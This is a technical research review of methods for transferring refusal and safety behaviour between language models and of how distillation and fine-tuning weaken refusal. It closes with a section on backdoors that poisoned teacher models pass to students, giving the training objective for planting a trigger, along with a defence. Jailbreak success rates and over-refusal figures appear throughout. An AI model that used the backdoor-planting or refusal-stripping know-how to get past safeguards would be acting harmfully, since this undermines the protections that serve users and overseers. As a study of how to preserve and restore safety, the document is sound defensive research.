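They moved task vectors between two releases of CLIP, a model that connects images and text. The releases have the same architecture but different training data.

| Task | New model alone | Vector added directly | Vector added after TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 49.0% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
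| House numbers (SVHN) | 46.0% | 24.0% | 49.6% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43.4% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 55.0% | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 50.7% | 50.9% | 56.7% |

Reordering prevented the damage from direct addition but carried over little of the skill. The fine-tuned source models scored above 95% on the three image tasks. The 56.7% score on film reviews is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues didn't test refusal, but a safety vector that transferred this weakly would not restore most of the missing refusals.

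### Keeping only the changes that help

A later method, GradFix, leaves the units in their original places and discards the parts of the vector that would do harm. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, used a few labelled examples of the task to calculate the gradient $g$ of the new model's loss. If $g_i$ is positive, raising weight $i$ raises the loss. GradFix keeps an entry of the task vector only if it moves the weight the other way:

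$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} \alpha\,\tau_i & \text{if } \tau_i\, g_i < 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For a small enough $\alpha$, the change in the loss is approximately

$$\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i = -\alpha \sum_{i\ \text{kept}} |g_i|\,|\tau_i| \;\le\; 0.$$

For example, if the vector is $\tau = (0.3, -0.2, 0.1)$ and the gradient is $g = (-2, -1, 5)$, adding the whole vector scaled by $\alpha$ raises the loss by about $0.1\alpha$. GradFix keeps only the first entry, which lowers the loss by about $0.6\alpha$. With several examples, GradFix chooses the sign of each gradient entry by a vote across them.

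With one labelled image per class, GradFix raised a CLIP model's average accuracy on five image tasks from 54.4% to 64.5%. Direct addition reached 54.8%, and full fine-tuning reached 94.7%. In transfer between two versions of T5, a Google language model, GradFix used 50 examples per class and raised average accuracy on five text classification tasks from 43.5% to 58.5%. Full fine-tuning reached 89.4%.

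The mask removes every entry that would raise the loss, so the loss is guaranteed to fall for any vector, even random noise. That guarantee is therefore not evidence of transfer. The control in the paper's comparison of masks randomises the mask and keeps the real vector. A more informative test would randomise the vector and keep the real mask.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same few examples is a more useful comparison. With one example per class, GradFix reached 61.9% on satellite images and ordinary fine-tuning reached 56.6%, so the old vector probably does contribute something. This advantage can disappear with more examples. With five per class, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on RESISC45, another set of aerial scenes (73.0% against 71.6%).

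GradFix has not been tested on refusal, where the labelled examples would be harmful requests paired with refusals. A company that had such examples could also train the model on them directly, and a few dozen may be enough if the model has already had safety training.

### Models of different widths

TransFusion and GradFix both need weight matrices of the same size. THESEUS, from Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, drops this condition by comparing activations. It runs the same inputs through both models and, for each layer, finds the rotations $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ that bring the old model's input and output activations closest to the new model's. It then translates the weight change:

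$$\tau_B = T_{\text{out}}^{\top}\, \tau_A\, T_{\text{in}}.$$

(The paper prints the transposes the other way round, which doesn't fit the matrix shapes it defines.) The right-hand side converts an activation of the new model into the old model's terms, applies the old change, and converts the result back.

THESEUS used 320 images for alignment and raised a wider CLIP model's average accuracy on eight image tasks from 58.8% to 68.4%, compared with 90.4% from fine-tuning that model. It reached 71.4% on two models of equal width with one image per class, about the same as GradFix (71.2%) and well above TransFusion (61.5%). The alignment needs no labels, though the researchers used some to choose the strength of the transfer. They also transferred a summarising skill between language models, but not refusal.

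### Carrying an intervention across an activation map

A company can skip the weight change entirely and carry over an intervention on activations, such as adding a refusal direction. It runs a set of prompts through both models, records the activations $h_A$ and $h_B$ at corresponding layers, and fits a matrix $M$ that predicts one from the other:

$$\min_M \sum_{p} \lVert h_B(p) - M h_A(p) \rVert^2.$$

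If $r_A$ is a refusal direction in the aligned model, $M r_A$ is its translation.

A map fitted on ordinary prompts can transfer refusal only if those prompts vary, at least slightly, along the directions that refusal uses. In the tiny models, a fit on varied prompts would show that the units are swapped. But if every prompt had a harm input of zero, A's harm unit would never change, and the fit could not determine where to map it.

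*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer and colleagues, ICML 2025) presented maps of this kind. The interventions included refusal and backdoor removal, according to *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026).

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) maps refusal directions between two Llama models and a Qwen model, with results that depend on how refusal is measured. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2's average probability of choosing the refusing answer rose from 74.2% to 88.6% with Qwen's direction and to 88.7% with its own. When the models wrote their own answers, the results were mixed. Each model's own direction slightly lowered the refusal score in that test, so it can't show whether the mapping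 between models works.

### Command-V

Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, carried over a trained *adapter*, a small module that changes a model's activations, instead of a fixed direction. They trained adapters on 10,000 harmful and harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. To connect the models, they used 1,030 ordinary prompts, such as a request for help with a book club invitation, and fitted a map in each direction. The receiving model then changes its activation $h$ as follows:

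$$h \leftarrow h + M_{D \to R}\; \Delta\big(M_{R \to D}\, h\big).$$

Here $D$ is the donor, $R$ the recipient and $\Delta$ the change the donor's adapter would make. The first map converts the recipient's activation into the donor's activation space, the adapter calculates a change there, and the second map converts that change back into the recipient's space. These steps apply only at the last token of the prompt.

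The table gives the attack success rate on 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and over-refusal on 221 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

| Model | Measure | Original | Own adapter | Adapter from the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success | 36.9% | 28.6% | 20.4% |
| | Over-refusal | 1.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Attack success | 31.3% | 12.2% | 16.4% |
| | Over-refusal | 3.2% | 8.6% | 14.5% |

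The borrowed adapter worked better than the 8B model's own, but the latter may have been badly trained, since an earlier checkpoint of it had reached 21.1%, almost as low as the borrowed one. Borrowing also led to more refusals of harmless prompts, particularly in the smaller model, which refused 32 of the 221, compared with 7 before.

These results are weak evidence about unrelated models. Meta made the 3B model by pruning the 8B one and training the result further, so the two are closely related despite their different widths. Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues report that stronger refusal transferred less well between dissimilar architectures, and they couldn't predict which pairs would work.

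The map itself may lose information. An activation in the 8B model has 4,096 numbers, but a map fitted by this method on 1,030 prompts can carry at most 1,030 independent directions and discards anything outside them. Fitting the map on more prompts would be an easy improvement to try.

### From a small model to a large one

*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the image method of the same name, studied unsafe tool calls. A tool call is an instruction a model sends to other software, for example to filter job applicants. A model can refuse in words and still send a harmful call, so measuring only verbal refusals would miss such calls.

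They estimated a direction linked to unsafe calls in a smaller model and translated it to a larger model using a map fitted on benign tool requests. Subtracting it from the larger model's activations lowered the rate of unsafe calls by 7.7 percentage points in a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model and by 35.2 points in Llama-3.1-70B. Performance on legitimate tool use changed by less than three points in every experiment. They also tried a Qwen pair, but the larger model made no relevant calls to suppress in the tests used to choose how strongly to subtract the direction.

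Random directions changed the rates in the larger models by at most 1.6 points, which rules out general disturbance as the explanation. The size of the Llama result depends on the judge model. With other judges, the reduction ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points, and two of them disagreed on 59% of the calls in an audit. A more serious problem appeared when directions were added to make the 70B model less safe. A direction computed from shuffled labels raised unsafe calls by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 points for the translated direction. At least some of the effect in that model may therefore be unrelated to the difference between safe and unsafe requests.

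Although the map uses no harmful prompts, Bonás and colleagues needed harmful scenarios to find the direction in the smaller model and more of them to set its strength in the larger one.

### From a language model to an image generator

Poppi and colleagues attempted a transfer between less similar models, from a language model to an image generator. They took 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene, one safe and one unsafe, and averaged the differences between their activations in the language model to get a direction. They then fitted a map between the two models on 27,000 harmless texts from Wikipedia and image captions, used it to translate the direction, and added the result inside the image generator. The generator draws a safer picture instead of declining the request, so the experiment concerns harmlessness, not refusal.

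The table shows the share of unsafe images generated from 4,703 risky prompts, with Llama-3.1-8B as the source. "Own direction" comes from safe and unsafe prompts run through the generator's own text encoder. The numbers in parentheses are FID scores, which measure how far images made from harmless captions are from a reference set, so lower is better.

| Generator | Unmodified | Random direction | Own direction | Translated by rotation | Translated by regression |
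|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% (29.2) | 28.1% (31.8) | 8.5% (35.3) | 3.8% (34.4) | 11.0% (35.5) |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% (34.5) | 29.9% (36.6) | 9.6% (43.5) | 3.5% (49.1) | 12.4% (42.4) |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% (31.5) | 22.2% (42.1) | 16.3% (34.6) | 8.7% (43.1) | 17.1% (33.9) |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% (31.7) | 17.1% (45.8) | 9.1% (42.1) | 0.2% (73.5) | 10.5% (42.2) |

The evidence is clearest for the two Flux models, where translated directions removed most of the unsafe images and random directions had little effect. On the other two generators, a random direction also removed more than two-fifths of the unsafe images, so some of the improvement there may come from disturbing the generator. The 0.2% for Z-Image-Turbo came with a large loss of image quality.

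Even when the target is an image generator, the map connects two models that process text. These generators first pass the prompt through a text encoder, and Poppi and colleagues changed the activations there. The encoder in Qwen-Image is a vision-language model, and the one in Z-Image-Turbo is a Qwen3 language model.

### A shared representation or a usable map

A successful transfer doesn't prove that two models represent refusal in the same way. Suppose a map fits perfectly, so that $M h_A(p) = h_B(p)$ for every prompt used to fit it, and suppose those prompts include harmful and harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average on both sides gives

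$$M r_A = r_B.$$

The map turns A's refusal direction into B's no matter how differently the two models represent refusal. A flexible map can usually fit well when there are fewer prompts than activation dimensions.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, raised this objection and answered it by restricting the map between models to a rotation. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Falcon-Mamba-7B, which processes text through a running memory instead of attention. They argue that a rotation cannot construct a refusal direction. But a rotation can turn any single direction onto any other, and they fitted theirs on both harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between those two groups is probably among the largest in the data, so the fitted rotation would tend to align it across the two models anyway.

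They also fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs of prompts, and it then failed to transfer a harm detector. This control shows that the pairing matters, but it doesn't settle the objection, because if the mismatched pairs mix harmful prompts with harmless ones, any map fitted on them would fail.

The paper's best evidence comes from leaving out a whole category of prompts when fitting the rotation. On the hardest category, Llama's detector scored 0.75 in Falcon-Mamba, close to the 0.78 of Falcon-Mamba's own detector, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rotation had therefore captured something more general than the examples used to fit it.

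A model can recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway, so a shared sense of harm doesn't guarantee that refusal is shared too. Bosco and Srinivasan tested the effect on behaviour by removing translated directions. In all six transfers, this made the receiving model answer harmful requests about as readily as removing its own direction did. But these tests used the flexible kind of map, fitted on harmful and harmless prompts, so the objection applies in full. Adding the direction whenever a detector fired worked no better as a defence than returning a fixed refusal.

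The results from maps fitted only on benign text are harder to dismiss, because those maps couldn't simply copy the target's contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. But Wikipedia covers wars and crimes, so a map fitted on "benign" text may still capture how each model represents violence. The image results are also evidence against a single safety direction shared up to rotation. Poppi and colleagues gave the rotated and regression-based directions the same length, yet on Z-Image-Turbo one left 0.2% of images unsafe and the other 10.5%, so the two maps must have produced different directions.

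On balance, the evidence supports usable linear maps and some shared representation of harm. It doesn't establish a shared representation of refusal.

### What each method needs

| Method | Condition on the models | Inputs for matching them | Examples of the behaviour | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | Same architecture | None | None | Classification |
| GradFix | Same architecture | None | A few labelled ones for the target | Classification |
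| THESEUS | Widths may differ | The same inputs through both | Labels to tune the strength | Classification, summarising |
| Huang and colleagues | Families may differ | Contrasting pairs of texts | The same pairs | Refusal |
| Command-V | Widths and depths may differ | 1,030 ordinary prompts | 10,000 prompts, source only | Refusal |
| Bonás and colleagues | Same family, sizes may differ | Benign tool requests | Harmful scenarios for both | Unsafe tool calls |
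| Poppi and colleagues | Families may differ | 27,000 benign texts | 1,000 pairs, source only | Unsafe images |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Architectures may differ | Harmful and harmless prompts | The same prompts, labelled | Refusal |

None of these experiments moves refusal between unrelated language models with a map fitted only on benign prompts, which is the company's new problem. Command-V comes closest, but its two models are related and both already refused most of the jailbreak prompts. Measurements by Weng and colleagues suggest that safety training mainly connects an existing representation of harm to refusal. If so, a translated direction may have little effect in a base model that lacks that connection.

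Translating a harm detector is a more modest use of the same maps. When labelled examples for the target model were scarce, Bosco and Srinivasan's translated detector caught a share of harmful prompts 11.4 percentage points higher than a detector trained only on those examples, with both at a 5% false alarm rate. The company could use a translated detector to decide when its new assistant should return a fixed refusal, but at that rate the assistant would also refuse one harmless question in twenty.

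## How distillation weakens or loses refusal

Distillation can also weaken refusal in a model that already has it. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on text from its own reasoning model, R1. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) compared the two Llama models on four sets of unsafe requests and found that the distilled model gave fewer safe responses on each. The share of safe responses fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on the broadest set and from 70.4% to 43.2% on requests to misuse a code interpreter. DeepSeek trained smaller models in the series on about 800,000 samples from R1, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that no safety training is documented for them.

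The loss seems to be smaller when a model only has to recognise risky content. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that six distilled models were 2.17% less accurate than the models they came from on a Chinese test of this skill. But we can't tell from public models which part of the training caused the damage.

### Harmless instructions and the chat template

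In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on three pairs of chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In each pair a larger model taught a smaller one that already had safety training. The prompts came from Dolly, a set of harmless instructions with reference answers. Half of the loss trained the student on the reference answer, and the other half was the usual KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities.

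They trained each student in two formats, the model's own chat template and plain text with the same instruction. The main tests all used the chat template, as a deployed assistant would. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests.

| Student | Test set | Before | After plain-text training | After chat-template training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
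| | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Chat-template training made every student less safe on both tests, and in two cases the attack success rate more than tripled. Plain-text training reduced safety much less. The 29.8% for Llama looks like an outlier, because the same setting gave 12.6% when the researchers reversed the direction of the KL divergence.

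Distillation itself may not be the main cause. Ordinary fine-tuning on the Dolly answers, with the chat template and no teacher, gave attack success rates of 53.2% for Gemma and 41.7% for Qwen on SORRY-Bench, about the same as distillation. The teachers may also have had less refusal to pass on than expected. Budathoki and colleagues describe them as fine-tuned models in one table, and fine-tuning the larger Gemma model on Dolly with the chat template raised its attack success rate from 12.1% to 46.4%.

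They explain the template's effect by proposing that refusal depends partly on the markers around a user's message. A student trained on thousands of helpful answers after those markers learns to answer helpfully there, whatever the request. Consistent with this, the refusal direction changed more after chat-template training than after plain-text training. Its cosine similarity to the original direction, where 1 means no change, was between 0.53 and 0.75 with the template and at least 0.97 with plain text.

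But plain-text training also did damage that didn't show up in the main tests. When the researchers presented SORRY-Bench's harmful requests as plain text, the Gemma student trained on plain text answered 41.0% of them, up from 19.9% for the original model. The Qwen student trained on plain text answered 57.7%, compared with 54.1% for the one trained with the chat template. All six students lost more refusal on SORRY-Bench when the requests came as plain text than in the chat template, regardless of their training format. Anyone who runs an open model can choose the format, so a company that trains on plain text should test its model in both. The company would also give up some skill, since the students trained with the chat template learned the Dolly task better.

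Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's, but their figures suggest that the loss of refusal depends on both. Gemma's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the student used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. The comparison doesn't include task scores for the mismatched pairs, so those students may have kept refusing because they learned less.

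### Medical skill without refusal

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, found a larger loss in a case close to the medical company's. They trained Llama 3 8B on harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, and the student's medical answers came to closely resemble the teacher's. But the student gave unsafe responses to dangerous medical prompts 86% of the time, up from 46% before the training. Meditron's rate was 66%.

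Jahan and Sun describe Meditron as safety-aligned, but it fails two thirds of such a test, so it has little refusal to pass on. Copying the teacher perfectly would have given the student a 66% failure rate, so the training on harmless answers probably weakened refusal by itself. Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that developers should expect such gaps. Distillation constrains only the behaviour that appears in its training data, so a student's task scores don't show what it will refuse.

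### Training against refusal itself

Harmless data can include questions that a model would have refused. Suppose a nurse asks about sedative doses, and the chat model opens its answer with a refusal word with probability $q$. The training answer opens with a helpful word instead. The derivative of the fine-tuning loss with respect to the refusal word's raw score $z_{\text{refuse}}$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{\text{refuse}}}\big(-\log p_{\text{helpful}}\big) = q.$$

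Training therefore pushes the refusal word down in proportion to how likely it was, about fifteen times as strongly at $q = 0.88$ as at $q = 0.06$. This would fix an over-refusal if it affected only the nurse's question, but it may also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the medical company's starting model. They wrote four versions of each of 100 harmless instructions, with the model more inclined to refuse each successive version. Every version kept the original harmless answer, so the four datasets differed only in their instructions. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each dataset, and a judge scored each copy's responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

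| Share of training prompts the model refused beforehand | Harmfulness after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The model scored 1.01 before training and 1.00 after training on the original instructions. It became more harmful when trained on prompts it had refused more often. With only one model trained on each dataset, the small difference between 1.62 and 1.72 may be chance, but the difference between the first and last datasets is less likely to be.

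A high initial refusal rate on the training prompts wasn't enough on its own to weaken refusal. In another experiment, the same model initially refused 91% of the prompts in one dataset and 94% in another. It answered 69% of harmful requests after training on the first dataset, but only 5% after training on the second. In the second dataset, the wording that provoked refusals always appeared in the same place, so the model could learn to ignore it there without changing its other refusals. Refusal weakened most when the model couldn't learn such a narrow exception.

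This is a plausible reason for medical fine-tuning to weaken refusal, because many legitimate clinical questions mention overdoses, poisons or controlled drugs. Whether it explains the Dolly results is less clear, because Budathoki and colleagues didn't count how many of the instructions their students would have refused. The size of the effect also depends on how common such questions are. The harmfulness score after training was 1.33 when they made up a tenth of 1,000 training examples and 2.47 when they made up the whole set.

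A filter for harmful content won't find these examples. Llama Guard flagged none of the rewritten data that Wang, Hu and colleagues used in their main experiment. The medical company could instead run its training questions through the original chat model and count the refusals. If there are many, deciding whether to keep those questions is difficult, because training on good answers to them is also the obvious way to reduce over-refusal. Adding refusals of harmful requests on the same subjects might help the model keep distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

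### When the data consists of refusals

Distillation can compromise safety even when the student is trained on a safe model's responses to harmful requests. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages. They tested these students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages. On this test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time.

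All three students did worse after training. The researchers suspected that the teacher's more nuanced responses were the cause, so they repeated the training with only its simple refusals. The table shows the share of unsafe answers and the students' accuracy on school maths problems.

| Student | Measure | Before | All responses | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Unsafe answers | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
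| | Maths | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Unsafe answers | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| | Maths | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unsafe answers | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| | Maths | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

Gemma's rise of 16.6 percentage points and Qwen's smaller rise both held up in repeat training runs with other random seeds. Llama's rise of 1.4 points was not statistically significant.

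Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose three causes that may act together. The first is the *boundary* answer, which is safe but comes close to harmful material. Examples include a careful discussion of a controversial historical event and a partial agreement to take part in a risky role-play. A judge model put 33.1% of o1-mini's responses in this group and classed 57.2% as simple refusals. A student that copies the careful tone without the judgement behind it may learn that engaging with such requests is acceptable.

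The second proposed cause is that distillation amplifies the teacher's occasional failures. The third is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task overwrites earlier learning, including safety training. The students' lower maths scores show that they forgot something, but forgetting alone can't explain why Llama and Qwen became less safe. Training on simple refusals lowered their maths scores about as much, yet made both models safer than they were originally.

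The experiment with simple refusals therefore favours the first cause, although it changed more than one thing. Nearly a tenth of the responses were neither boundary answers nor simple refusals, and these were also removed. If some of them were unsafe, removing them would have helped too. The training set also shrank to about 16,000 examples, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with a random selection of the same size. They also didn't measure over-refusal, which is an obvious risk for a student trained only on short refusals.

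*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) has a better control. The researchers trained students on R1's safe responses to jailbreaks, including the reasoning before each answer. In some examples, R1 rejected the harmful request but hesitated over the harmless-looking story around it, such as whether to play the character the jailbreak described. With every training set fixed at 250 examples, removing other risky kinds of reasoning but keeping the hesitant examples brought no improvement. Removing the hesitant examples as well reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

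Safety filtering raised the share of responses that contained the hesitation from 33% to 66%, because the filter mainly removed other responses. Zhang, Loye and colleagues then told R1 to refuse harmful requests at once, without looking for ways to comply. PAIR, an automated attack, succeeded 13% of the time on average against four students trained on these new responses, compared with 63% when they were trained on R1's usual safe responses. Over-refusal was higher for all four after training on the new responses, at 5% to 11%.

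However, training on short refusals doesn't work for every student. When the training data paired each jailbreak with a fixed one-line refusal and no reasoning, the average attack success rate against Qwen3-14B fell from 60.0% to 1.3%. The same data left the rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B unchanged at 63.3%.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Experiments on small models give some support to the idea that distillation amplifies a teacher's failures. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) examines whether students copy a teacher's wrong answers more readily than its right ones. The experiments used image, audio and text models, none of which involved refusal. As in the Dolly experiment, the loss combined the correct answers with the teacher's probabilities, and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 set the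 teacher's share.

Two models can agree without one having learned from the other, so the researchers used two controls. The first was a model that started from the same weights as the teacher but trained independently, on the same data in a different order. The second kept the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class. This shows how much of the benefit comes from making the student less confident, regardless of the teacher's predictions. In the image and audio experiments, the second control often produced more accurate models than real distillation did.

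The teacher's errors transferred most strongly in Nano-GPT, a small network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Compared with the better control, distillation raised the student's agreement with the teacher by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by only about 2 points where it was right.

The loss suggests a reason. For any wrong answer $k$, its derivative with respect to the student's score for $k$ is

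$$p_S(k) - \alpha\, p_T(k).$$

The first term lowers the student's probability of giving the wrong answer, and the second raises it in proportion to the probability the teacher gives that answer. The student already learns the correct answers from the data, so the teacher adds most where it disagrees with those answers.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained a teacher on text in which "tha" replaced "the". When the models completed a word beginning with "th", the independent control wrote "tha" about 106 times and "the" 665 times. A student with $\alpha = 0.9$ wrote "tha" 436 times and "the" 344 times, close to the teacher's 454 and 285. A student with $\alpha = 0.1$ wrote "tha" no more often than the control. A specific mistake can therefore transfer almost completely, but only if $\alpha$ gives the teacher enough weight.

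The difference between 10 points and 2 points is weaker evidence that distillation transfers errors more readily than right answers. Independently trained models already tend to agree on right answers, so agreement on those has less room to rise. Suppose the control matches 90% of the teacher's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If distillation closed the same share of each gap, say a fifth, agreement would still rise by only 2 points on the right answers and by 10 on the wrong ones.

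The result also may not apply to a repair that trains only on the teacher's outputs, because such a repair has no separate correct answers to make the teacher's good behaviour redundant. In the multilingual study, copying o1-mini's failures at their original rate would have left Gemma at about 3%, so only strong amplification could account for its 21.6%. The researchers could have tested for amplification by removing the unsafe responses from the training data and keeping the boundary answers.

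### Why some repairs work and others fail

Distillation doesn't always harm safety. Askin and colleagues restored misaligned models almost completely by distilling from the original aligned model. No single experiment has varied all the conditions that might explain why results differ, so the following comparison is inferred from separate studies that used different models and tests.

| Experiment | Teacher and student | Training signal | Student before training | Result |
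|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askin and colleagues | Same starting weights | Text or probabilities | Safety-trained, then damaged | Nearly full recovery |
| Fu and colleagues | Same model | Probabilities | Weak refusal in most cases | Much safer |
| Zhang, Loye and colleagues | Different models | Text | Weak against jailbreaks | Clearly safer in three of four cases |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Different models | Text | Mostly safe | Clearly less safe in two of three cases |
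| Budathoki and colleagues | Same family, different sizes | Reference answers and probabilities | Safety-trained | Less safe |
| Jahan and Sun | Different models | Text | Unsafe on 46% of prompts | Less safe |

Repairs seem to work better when the teacher and student share starting weights. They did in the most successful repairs and in none of the clear failures. Fu and colleagues' result fits this pattern, since safe answers from a larger outside teacher made Qwen3-8B less safe. But shared weights can't be essential, because R1's responses improved three students that were unrelated or more distantly related to it.

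Access to the teacher's full probabilities seems to matter less. Askin and colleagues got nearly the same recovery from text alone, while Budathoki and colleagues used full probabilities and their students still lost refusal. *To Distill or Not to Distill*, a 2025 conference submission cited by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, found that distilling with probabilities damaged safety about 50% more than distilling with text.

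How much refusal the training signal contains probably matters more. In the Dolly experiment, when the reference answer is helpful, the loss is lowest if the student gives a refusal word the probability $\alpha\, p_T$. If the teacher would refuse a prompt with probability 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the student learns to refuse it with probability 0.45. Even a perfectly aligned teacher would then teach the student to refuse such prompts half as often as it does. Training on the teacher's text also weakens refusal if someone removes the teacher's refusals first. Otherwise, the text contains refusals about as often as the teacher's probabilities imply.

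The result also depends on how safe the student already is. On plain harmful requests, training on R1's usual safe responses lowered the attack success rate of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 60% to 20%. The same training raised Qwen3-14B's rate from 4% to 8%, a difference of only two requests out of 50. A student that already refuses reliably has little room to improve by learning from another model's responses, and more room to get worse. Matching o1-mini would have improved Gemma's rate of 5.0% by only about two points. Careful selection can still improve a safe student, as GR-SAP did with Llama 3 by writing new refusals for requests the model had answered.

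The medical company's case is closer to the successful repairs, because its model has lost much of its refusal and shares its starting weights with the original chat model. But if the company discards the chat model's refusals as unhelpful, or adds textbook answers to questions the chat model declines, the training will work against the refusals it is supposed to restore.

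## What else crosses over: backdoors, hidden traits and unplanned refusal

Distillation doesn't single out refusal, and misaligned teachers passed on bad advice even through answers that a filter had approved. A teacher may also contain a *backdoor*, a behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. To plant one in an image classifier $T$, the attacker trains it towards two goals at once:

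$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \big[\, L(T(x),\, y) + L(T(x+\delta),\, t) \,\big].$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss. The first term trains the model to predict the correct class $y$ for an ordinary image $x$, and the second trains it to predict the attacker's class $t$ for any image with the trigger $\delta$ added. The finished model classifies ordinary images accurately, so an accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor.

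### Ten poisoned teachers

In 2023, Hong and colleagues tested whether students inherit backdoors from their teachers. They trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers as teachers, each with its own kind of trigger, such as a small grid in the corner, a watermark or a faint pattern across the whole image. The *backdoor success rate*, the share of triggered images that a model puts in the attacker's class, was at least 94% for every teacher. They then used four methods to distill each teacher into a narrower network.

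Distillation on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images passed on no backdoor, and the highest success rate in any of these students was 17.8%. The three data-free methods (Micaelli and Storkey's generator, CMI, and Asano and Saeed's patches from a single photograph) each passed on between three and eight of the ten backdoors with a success rate above 90%. Triggers that spread over the whole image transferred poorly, and two had success rates below 1% in students trained with the generator.

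Hong and colleagues propose two routes by which a backdoor could pass from teacher to student. One is through the images invented by the generator, which is trained to maximise disagreement between the two models. Suppose teacher and student agree on a picture of a frog, so the picture adds nothing to that disagreement. With the trigger added, the teacher gives "truck" a probability of 0.99, while the student, which has no backdoor, still gives it 0.02. The divergence is then at least 3.8 nats, so the generator may learn to draw something like the trigger. This could be a problem for anyone who wants to use the same search to find requests that a student no longer refuses.

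The other route is through the teacher's outputs. Students trained on the photograph patches acquired the watermark backdoor with a 100% success rate, even though the teacher had no part in making the patches and nobody had put a trigger in them. The teacher's probabilities on those patches must have transmitted the backdoor.

The two routes are hard to separate, because a patch can resemble a trigger by accident. Hong and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the teacher's outputs on triggered images, then applied it to the teacher's outputs on the patches. The classifier flagged three to four times as many patches for the watermark teacher as for a teacher whose backdoor hadn't transferred. The same test gave no clear result on generated images, so the first route is plausible but unproven.

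### A defence and its price

Their defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD), has a step for each route. The first step copies the teacher and randomly shuffles the channels (separate feature maps) in the copy's last layers. The classification of an ordinary image depends on many channels, so the shuffled copy usually classifies it differently. A trigger depends on only a few channels, and its effect often survives the shuffling. If the teacher and the copy choose the same class, ABD treats the image as suspicious and steers the generator away from such images or, with photograph patches, gives them less weight in the loss.

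The second step comes near the end of training:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( S_\theta(x_i) \,\big\|\, S_\theta(x_i + \delta) \big).$$

The inner step searches for one small pattern $\delta$ that changes the student's answers on many images at once, as a trigger would. The outer step trains the student to give the same answers with and without that pattern.

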